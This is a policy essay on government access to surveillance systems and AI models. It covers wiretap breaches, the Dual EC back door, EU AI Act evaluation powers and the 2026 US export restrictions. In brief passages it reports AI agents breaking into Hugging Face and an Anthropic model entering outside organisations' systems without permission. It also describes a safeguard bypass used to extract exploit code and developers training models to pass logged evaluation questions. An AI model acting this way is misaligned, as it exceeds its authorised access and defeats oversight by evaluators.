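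The FBI told Congress that the system was unclassified, in a notice that the Associated Press obtained and Newsday reported on. The system held personal details of people under investigation, along with the results of pen registers, which record the numbers a phone dials, and of trap-and-trace orders, which record incoming calls. The FBI told The Hill that the intruders came in through a third party. It named no culprit, although several outlets reported that officials suspected hackers linked to China.

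The breach may have been limited. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a 'Major Incident'* cites a report that it affected systems in the US Virgin Islands and not the bureau's headquarters. Even so, this kind of harm follows most directly from government access, because the state has to store what it obtains in order to use it, and the stored records become a new target.

### The Athens affair

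At Vodafone Greece, intruders used the intercept functions to tap about a hundred mobile phones, starting in the summer of 2004. The targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several senior ministers. EFF puts the surveillance at ten months. *The Athens Affair* (2007), a reconstruction of the operation by the Greek computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, dates the tapping from about August 2004 to March 2005, which is closer to seven months.

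Ericsson, the Swedish company that made Vodafone's exchanges, offered lawful intercept in two parts. Software inside the exchange copied the calls, and a separate management system let staff enter the authorised taps. Vodafone had received the copying software in a 2003 upgrade but had never bought the management system. The intruders hid programs in the exchanges to activate the copying software directly. Whenever a targeted phone made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy to one of 14 prepaid phones.

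The missing management system probably made the intrusion harder to notice. In a complete installation, an auditor could have compared the taps running in the exchange with the list of authorised ones. Vodafone had no such list because, as far as its staff knew, the company was not tapping anyone.

In January 2005 the intruders updated their programs, and the update accidentally interfered with text messages. Customers complained that messages were not arriving, Ericsson investigated, and in early March it told Vodafone what it had found. Vodafone's chief executive then had the programs removed, which warned the intruders before the police could trace the prepaid phones. Greek investigators later suspected US intelligence. In 2015 the authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official, but no court has convicted anyone.

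This is the clearest case of an access mechanism causing the harm. The exchange already contained functions for copying calls, and without them the intruders would have had to write much more software. Vodafone was not using these functions for official wiretaps, so a Greek wiretap mandate was not the direct cause. More likely, Ericsson built them for customers in countries that required them and included them in software it sold more widely. If so, a mandate in one country weakened security in another. But the intruders also needed deep knowledge of Ericsson's exchanges and a way into Vodafone's network, perhaps with help from inside.

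### NSA staff who spied on partners

Authorised staff with standing access to a searchable collection of data can abuse it without breaking into anything. In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley that his office had substantiated twelve cases of deliberate misuse of the agency's surveillance systems since the start of 2003. Most involved current or former partners and other acquaintances. However, the NSA had gathered the data for foreign intelligence, not through equipment required by CALEA.

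The agency learned of the cases in different ways. In 2005, one employee looked up six email addresses of a former girlfriend on his first day with access to the system, and said he had wanted to practise. An audit caught him four days later. Another monitored the phone numbers of nine foreign women between 1998 and 2003, and the agency found out only because a woman he was involved with suspected that he was listening to her calls. Several others admitted their actions when the agency questioned them, some during a polygraph test.

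Punishments included loss of rank and pay, and some employees resigned before the agency could discipline them. Twelve cases in about a decade is few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff, but the count includes only people who were caught or confessed. Phone companies have had insider problems too. Abelson and colleagues reported in 2015 that Telecom Italia employees appeared to have enabled illegal wiretaps on 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006.

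### Dual EC, Juniper and the NIST curves

A state can also obtain access by secretly weakening encryption. In 2006 NIST approved Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

Dual EC uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s* that changes at every step. The generator multiplies *Q* by *s* and releases all but 16 bits of the result's horizontal coordinate. It also multiplies *P* by *s*, and the horizontal coordinate of that result becomes the next secret number. If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*, they can recover the point *sQ* by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *dsQ* = *sP*, whose horizontal coordinate is the next secret number. They can then predict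 everything the generator produces afterwards, which is far harder to do without *d*.

Microsoft engineers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in 2007 but did not accuse the NSA of knowing *d*. NIST kept the standard. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual EC, and it later withdrew the algorithm. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its software.

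The American company Juniper Networks had used Dual EC in its firewalls since 2008, with its own value of *Q*. The design was supposed to hide the output by passing it through a second generator, but Stephen Checkoway and colleagues found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) that a programming error had skipped this step. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced *Q* with their own value, presumably one whose matching *d* they knew. They could then decrypt traffic that Juniper's customers sent through supposedly private connections. Juniper didn't discover the change until a code review in December 2015.

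No law required Juniper to use Dual EC, although Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the US Defense Department had pressed the company to include it. The intruders could edit the source code, so they could also have planted a different weakness. But Dual EC made their work easy to do and hard to notice, because they only had to change the number that determined who could use the back door rather than design one themselves.

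Suspicion then spread to other standards that the NSA had helped to write. In 2000, NIST had adopted a widely used set of elliptic curves. Each curve was derived from a long number called a seed, and the NSA had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. In principle, the agency could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. According to an NSA employee's recollection, the seeds came from a joke phrase, but people who followed this lead did not find their origin.

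Anthropic reported in "Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins" (October 2026) that one of its AI models had taken less than half an hour to trace the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it in "The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed" (October 2026). This origin makes a back door in the curves much less plausible.

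The suspicion had still been reasonable, because the NSA had explained neither standard, and for years outsiders could not tell the compromised one from the apparently innocent one. Secret government access to one product can therefore make people distrust others that the government left alone.

### The wiretaps that went to plan

Most lawful wiretaps never make the news. US federal and state judges authorised 4,148 in 2015 and 3,225 in 2019, according to the federal courts' annual *Wiretap Report*, which excludes foreign intelligence orders. About four in five applications in 2015 concerned drugs. By the end of that year, the 2015 wiretaps had led to 4,448 arrests and 590 convictions. The conviction count usually rises in later reports because trials take time.

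These figures do not show how many of these people the police would have caught without a wiretap. But American law requires investigators to explain to the judge why other methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. If their explanations are honest, wiretaps are used mostly where the alternatives are poor. Judges reported rejecting no applications in 2015, which could mean that prosecutors apply carefully or that judges do not question them enough.

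Many access systems have no publicly known breach. Dozens of countries require lawful intercept equipment, and confirmed cases of outsiders taking it over are rare. Nobody is known to have stolen Clipper keys from the two agencies that held them, but so few people bought Clipper phones that a thief would have gained little.

The failure rate of access systems cannot be calculated, because neither the number of breaches nor the number of systems is available. The known breaches are only those that someone detected and disclosed. In Athens, the intruders might have continued for years if their update had not disrupted text messages, and poor logs at the American phone companies may have hidden other intrusions. Governments and companies also have reasons to keep quiet about the breaches they find. Successes are missing from the public record too, since phone companies do not report the years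 in which nobody misused their wiretap equipment.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose researchers know of ten breaches. If victims detect and disclose half of all breaches, there were 20 in total, but if they detect and disclose a tenth, there were 100. Suppose also that the systems have been running for a combined total of between 1,000 and 10,000 years. The chance that a given system is breached in a given year could then be anything from 0.2 to 10 per cent. Many governments might accept a 0.2 per cent risk for the sake of several thousand wiretaps a year. At 10 per cent, a country with ten such systems should expect about one breach a year.

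## What can the European Commission demand of an AI developer?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to make AI developers open their models to inspection. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, exercises this power under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) ranks the Commission's new powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They apply to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

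All such companies, which the Act calls providers, must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) illustrates with large-scale harms such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Their providers must also assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act therefore combines access with a duty of security, which the American wiretap law did not clearly do. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

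### From information request to fine

The Commission's mildest power, under Article 91 of the Act, is to request information. It may ask for the documents a provider must already keep and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

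Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, which means that its staff or experts working for it examine the model themselves. It can do this to check compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also do it to investigate systemic risk across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. An investigation of systemic risk does not require an information request first, so the AI Office could skip that step in an emergency. Before any evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

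If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it ask the provider to meet its obligations, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall is of little use once a company has published the weights. The provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

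Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The same maximum applies whether a provider breaks the Act's rules, misleads the Commission, ignores a corrective measure or refuses access to a model. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for refusing access, although Christoph gives one of 1 per cent.

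The Commission can fine a company only for intentional or negligent conduct, and it must first send its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. None of these articles lets officials take access to a model by force, so the Commission needs the company's cooperation. A company that refuses access risks a fine or restrictions on selling the model.

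Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the detailed procedure. It adds a faster route for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

### What access can include

Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Implementing Regulation, in force since 10 August, is much more specific. Its Article 2 lists APIs, "internal access", source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may also "inspect and modify the system state" while they interact with the model. The regulation does not define this phrase, which could plausibly cover both the system prompt and the model's internal states. An evaluator would then be able to change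 either one and see how the model's answer changed.

The access that evaluators can request has no upper limit, since it "may include but is not limited to" every level of access that the provider's own employees have. If some engineers can copy or retrain the weights, evaluators could in principle ask to do the same.

Business groups had objected to similar wording in the March 2026 draft. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes a complaint from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, that the standard would vary from company to company. BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, saw serious problems with proportionality and the protection of sensitive information.

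*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) welcomed the explicit list because it would reduce the risk of long court battles over what the Commission may see. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute also wanted the regulation to cover versions of a model without its safeguards, which reveal what the model could do if someone removed them. The final text does not mention these versions, but employee-level access would include any that employees can use.

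The list also partly closes a gap in any law that covers only "the model", because hosting infrastructure and employee-level access can include the filters and instructions around the model. It is less clear whether evaluators could read logs of users' conversations. Logs are not on the list, and Article 92 is meant for evaluating models, not investigating customers.

Of the four forms of mandate, the European power most resembles an evaluation on request, because every demand for access needs its own decision with a stated purpose and a deadline. But the regulation does not specify whether "access to model weights" means working with them on the developer's servers or receiving a copy. A copy would carry many of the risks of a deposited copy for as long as the Commission held it. The regulation also covers information that companies share in real time through an API, and requires the Commission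 to define how and for how long they share it. This provision creates no separate power to demand a live feed, but it suggests the drafters expected to use something like a temporary monitoring hook.

### Safeguards for the developer

The decision demanding access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including the time limit. The access must also be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A company could therefore argue that evaluators do not need a chatbot's weights if they only want to measure how often it refuses dangerous requests. AI & Partners had proposed the stricter wording "necessary and proportionate", and complained that companies had no way to contest the terms before complying. The final regulation does not add a way to do so, although a company could presumably ask the EU courts to suspend the decision.

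Providers must not obstruct an evaluation by technical means, and they must remove constraints that would materially impede it. The Commission can set minimum requirements for the speed and capacity of the access they give.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. Before appointing them, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one during at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols. A provider can object to an expert, but the objection is grounds for ending the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

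Uuk found the draft's rules on independence weaker than those of other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency, for example, excludes experts employed by a drug company in the past three years. The draft also did not cover research funding, access to computing or seats on advisory boards. The final version added the declaration of interests, but not the 12-month ban that Uuk wanted on joining an AI provider after an evaluation. An expert who has studied one company's weights can therefore join a competitor soon afterwards, bound only by the duty of confidentiality. Stricter rules would leave fewer evaluators available, because few people can evaluate frontier models and many of them work for the developers. Uuk accepted this and proposed ignoring experts' past ties to the industry until August 2028.

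Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. The Implementing Regulation extends these duties to outside experts. Neither text sets a technical standard for guarding weights, so "adequate" could mean much less than the security at a leading developer.

If the case moves towards a fine, the company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's whole file, including other companies' secrets, but its own employees cannot.

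### Access without a log

The most disputed safeguard is the logging of the Commission's access to a model. Under Article 2(3) of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could "track or record the Commission's access", as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

The reason is that a developer who sees the tests can prepare for them. Suppose evaluators send a model 500 questions to find out whether it would help someone make a nerve agent. An ordinary log would give the developer all 500. The developer could then train the model to refuse those questions without making it safer in general, and a second evaluation with the same questions would wrongly suggest that the model had become safer. Uuk supported the clause because providers could otherwise monitor the Commission's testing and adapt the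 model's behaviour.

Critics object that nobody outside the Commission could then check what its evaluators had done. AAE (2026), an association of European actuaries, pointed out that inspectors' access normally leaves an audit trail, which it called a key safeguard. Without one, the Commission would also find it harder to show what steps its evaluators took, and that could hurt its case if a company challenged a fine in court.

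The history of wiretapping supports the critics. An audit caught the NSA employee who had looked up a former girlfriend's email addresses. Vodafone Greece had no list of authorised taps, so it could not check for unauthorised ones. If the AI company had stopped recording an evaluator's access, a thief using that evaluator's stolen password would be just as hard to notice.

But the case for secrecy mainly concerns the content of the tests. A developer doesn't need to see the questions to record who connected, when, and how much data they took away, and those records are the most likely to reveal a theft of weights. The words "to the extent necessary" allow the Commission to leave this logging on, but don't guarantee that it will. The draft would have let the Commission order providers to "disable and remove" their logging measures. The final text says only "disable", and still doesn't require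 the Commission to keep its own log.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission did not publish the full list.

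Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations without permission. Both companies had volunteered documents about their models, but the AI Office wanted more information. It is unclear whether the office asked about the incidents in August or in separate requests later.

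As of early December 2026, the AI Office appears to have made only requests for information. But it may have demanded access to a model under Article 92 without the public knowing, since the regulation does not require the Commission to announce such decisions or publish evaluation results. Uuk had asked for published summaries.

### Does the Act cover incidents inside laboratories?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act applies to models that escape during testing. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), exempts research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market. Huxiu adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before that point. On this reading, most duties never apply to a model that a company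 only tests internally, however capable it is.

Providers of models already on sale must manage security and systemic risk, and the Commission can still ask how they do so even if the answers describe conditions in their test environments. The exemption may also not cover every model involved. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident was the company's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI had already released the same model in the EU, the tests took place after market placement.

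These arguments support information requests better than they support a demand for access. The plain wording of the Act would make it hard for the Commission to use Article 92 to inspect an unreleased model. The Commission may therefore have to wait for a release before it can compel an evaluation, even though an unreleased model can already attack outside systems.

### A small staff

Stan puts the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the AI Office has 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. If the Commission has more than 30 providers to supervise, it has roughly one evaluator for each. It has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain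 that recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. That would make thorough evaluations more realistic, but examining weights and internal states requires rare skills and a lot of computing power. The Commission will probably depend heavily on outside experts for this work, which makes the gaps in the independence rules more serious.

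## How voluntary is government access in the United States?

The United States has no law like the EU's AI Act that lets officials demand access to an AI model. Its main policy, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to cooperate. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that an executive order can impose new duties on companies only by enforcing powers that a law has already granted. A developer may therefore refuse. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used an older law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and an official later suggested that the department could do the same to other companies.

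### What the order provides

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, whereas the EU's rules on systemic risk also cover biological incidents and loss of control.

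The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. These partners are supposed to help protect critical infrastructure.

The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many summaries, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) and one by the law firm HSF Kramer, wrongly describe this as up to 30 days before public release. If a developer gives the government 30 days and then lets trusted partners use the model for three weeks before the public launch, the government will have had access 51 days before the public.

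Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These address several problems that arose with wiretapping systems, including abuse by authorised staff. But the order leaves the content of each requirement to the framework and, under its final section, creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A developer whose model leaked from a federal agency would need another legal basis for a claim, such as a contract.

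The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer is narrower than it may seem, because the order leaves intact the authority federal departments have under other laws, including the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

### The export-control directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model. The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.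 *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in this finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

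Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. When asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June the department let certain US organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions entirely. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocked harmless requests more often. The 30 June letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane quotes the department as reserving the right to reimpose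 the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

The directive restricted who could use the models but did not demand access for the government. On the day the restrictions ended, though, Anthropic promised designated government partners "expanded early access" to its most capable future models and their safeguards. It also promised technical staff and a large allocation of computing power for government testing and research. Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway. But it settled the terms while the government was restricting its two most capable products.

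### The preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the model became generally available the next day.

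Nothing public indicates that a legal order backed the request. OpenAI described the limited release as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for future models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government had already seen what GPT-5.6 could do, so the request concerned who else could use the model. That went beyond the kind of preview the executive order describes.

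### An unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials discussed it with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to show it only to companies taking part. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

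Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train for published tests and attackers could learn from them. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that some technical detail should be classified, but wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review. Export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret methods of assessment.

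The most important unknown for the security of the models is what "access" means. The order does not mention weights, APIs, source code or logs. Government testers might send questions through an API, work at the developer's offices or receive a copy of the weights, and each carries different risks.

The public evidence on where the tests run is indirect and mixed. Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power suggests that at least some run on the company's own systems. But if the NSA sends classified questions to a developer's servers, the developer may be able to read them. In the EU, the Commission can switch off logging during an evaluation, which addresses the same problem. The NSA could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but it would then need the weights.

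It is also unclear how long the government may keep what it receives, whether intelligence agencies may use a previewed model in their own operations, and whether developers may share the model with other governments. The government has not explained what happens if its testers find a serious problem on the thirtieth day. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Outsiders may also learn little about the test results. De Mooy cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

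The administration has since added more voluntary commitments. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation. Independent audits would let outsiders examine the companies without necessarily giving the state any access.

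On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Two weeks later, Gold reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) that the task force was focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. This would require no new powers from Congress, but current law includes the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June.

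### Voluntary or a licence in practice?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration in effect licenses new AI models, because it now decides what standards they must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But he thinks the action is an implicit threat to every other developer, and that the secrecy invites political misuse.

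Kessler's testimony supports Conner's point about the threat. When a congressman questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. A company that hears this from the head of export control has a strong reason to take part, even though the order calls participation voluntary.

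The administration can answer that companies cooperated before there was any such threat. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported similar testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Companies also benefit from cooperating, because government experts may find flaws before criminals do and a completed review may reassure customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presents the dispute with Anthropic as resolved. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes him saying in September that the administration trusted the company because "they've done what we asked". This also suggests that the administration's trust depends on compliance.

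Anthropic had not refused the government access before the June directive. By its own account, it had worked with the government for weeks before launch to test Fable's safeguards. The directive is therefore a poor example of punishment for withholding access, and it shows that cooperating did not guarantee a company could keep its model on the market.

Conner's argument is stronger for control over releases than for access to models. A full licensing system would require every developer to get permission before releasing a powerful model, but the public evidence mainly concerns two companies over about four weeks. No developer is publicly known to have lost anything because it refused to let the government test a model. Participation is still legally voluntary, but after June a company would take a serious commercial risk by declining.

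### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace this arrangement with a legal duty. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to mandating the kinds of access discussed here. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. On request, developers would have to provide information that could include a model's code, training data and weights. They could not deploy a model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The government could therefore end up holding copies of model weights.

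The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 takes a milder approach. De Mooy describes its main tools as transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers can calculate in advance whether rules based on such a threshold will apply to them. But De Mooy points out that relatively cheap changes after the main training can make a model more capable without taking it over the threshold. The act was still a discussion draft on 9 July, when the Congressional Research Service described it.

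In August, Conner called the AI Kill Switch Act and the recently introduced Frontier Act early attempts to address some of the problems he had raised. If a law lets the president restrict a model temporarily, Conner wants it to require disclosure and allow companies to go to court.

### Published rules and private pressure

The EU's powers have a clear legal basis in the AI Act, which specifies what the Commission may demand and the penalties a company may face for refusing. The American directive's legal basis is doubtful. It relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also cited a rule against exports that could help military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the directive applied to foreigners from every country.

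The directive also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this is questionable. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can legally count as exporting it, but only if the technology itself is released to that person. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or source code. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of Fable's abilities by training its own model on many of those answers. But the export rules do not treat handing over a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct it from the program.

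Mayer Brown adds that the export-control bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill to give the bureau power over remote access was also pending in Congress, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked that power. Sending the weights abroad would be much easier to classify as an export.

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, its evidence and its criteria for lifting the restrictions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the law requires for controls on emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

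Court review is also easier under published rules. A company fined under the AI Act can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. OpenAI had no comparable decision to challenge, because it had agreed to an informal request. Anthropic received a formal directive but chose to negotiate. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the directive. The government lifted the restrictions a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

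Even a longer-lasting restriction would be hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, so a company would probably have to argue that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Judicial review of agency action* also lets the government show classified evidence to the judge but not the company.

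Courts can still restrain government pressure in some cases. In a separate dispute with Anthropic over the use of its models in warfare and mass surveillance, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge found the measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The judge had temporarily blocked some of the measures earlier, but the ruling came in August, about six months after the dispute began, whereas the export restrictions were over in 18 days.

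The Commission's process is much more predictable than the Commerce Department's. The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to answer before it imposes a fine, whereas the Commerce Department gave Anthropic about an hour and a half to comply. In its final letter, the department set no criteria for reimposing the restrictions and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

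The informal approach has advantages. The American framework covers models under development, whereas the AI Act largely exempts them until they reach the market. Officials can also act quickly and adjust their requests as the technology changes. But a published law can include an emergency procedure, as the EU's does, so the need for speed does not justify keeping the rules secret.

The Clinton administration also used export controls to obtain access that it had promised not to require by law. But its 1996 offer on key recovery was public and open to every company, so the industry could organise and argue against it. Developers negotiating privately over the release of a single model have less opportunity to do so.

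## What does deeper access reveal that outside testing misses?

A regulator can learn much about a released AI model through an ordinary customer's account. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives direct evidence of how a system behaves, whatever its internal design, and carries lower risks than deeper access. The case for privileged access therefore depends on the questions a regulator cannot answer with an ordinary account.

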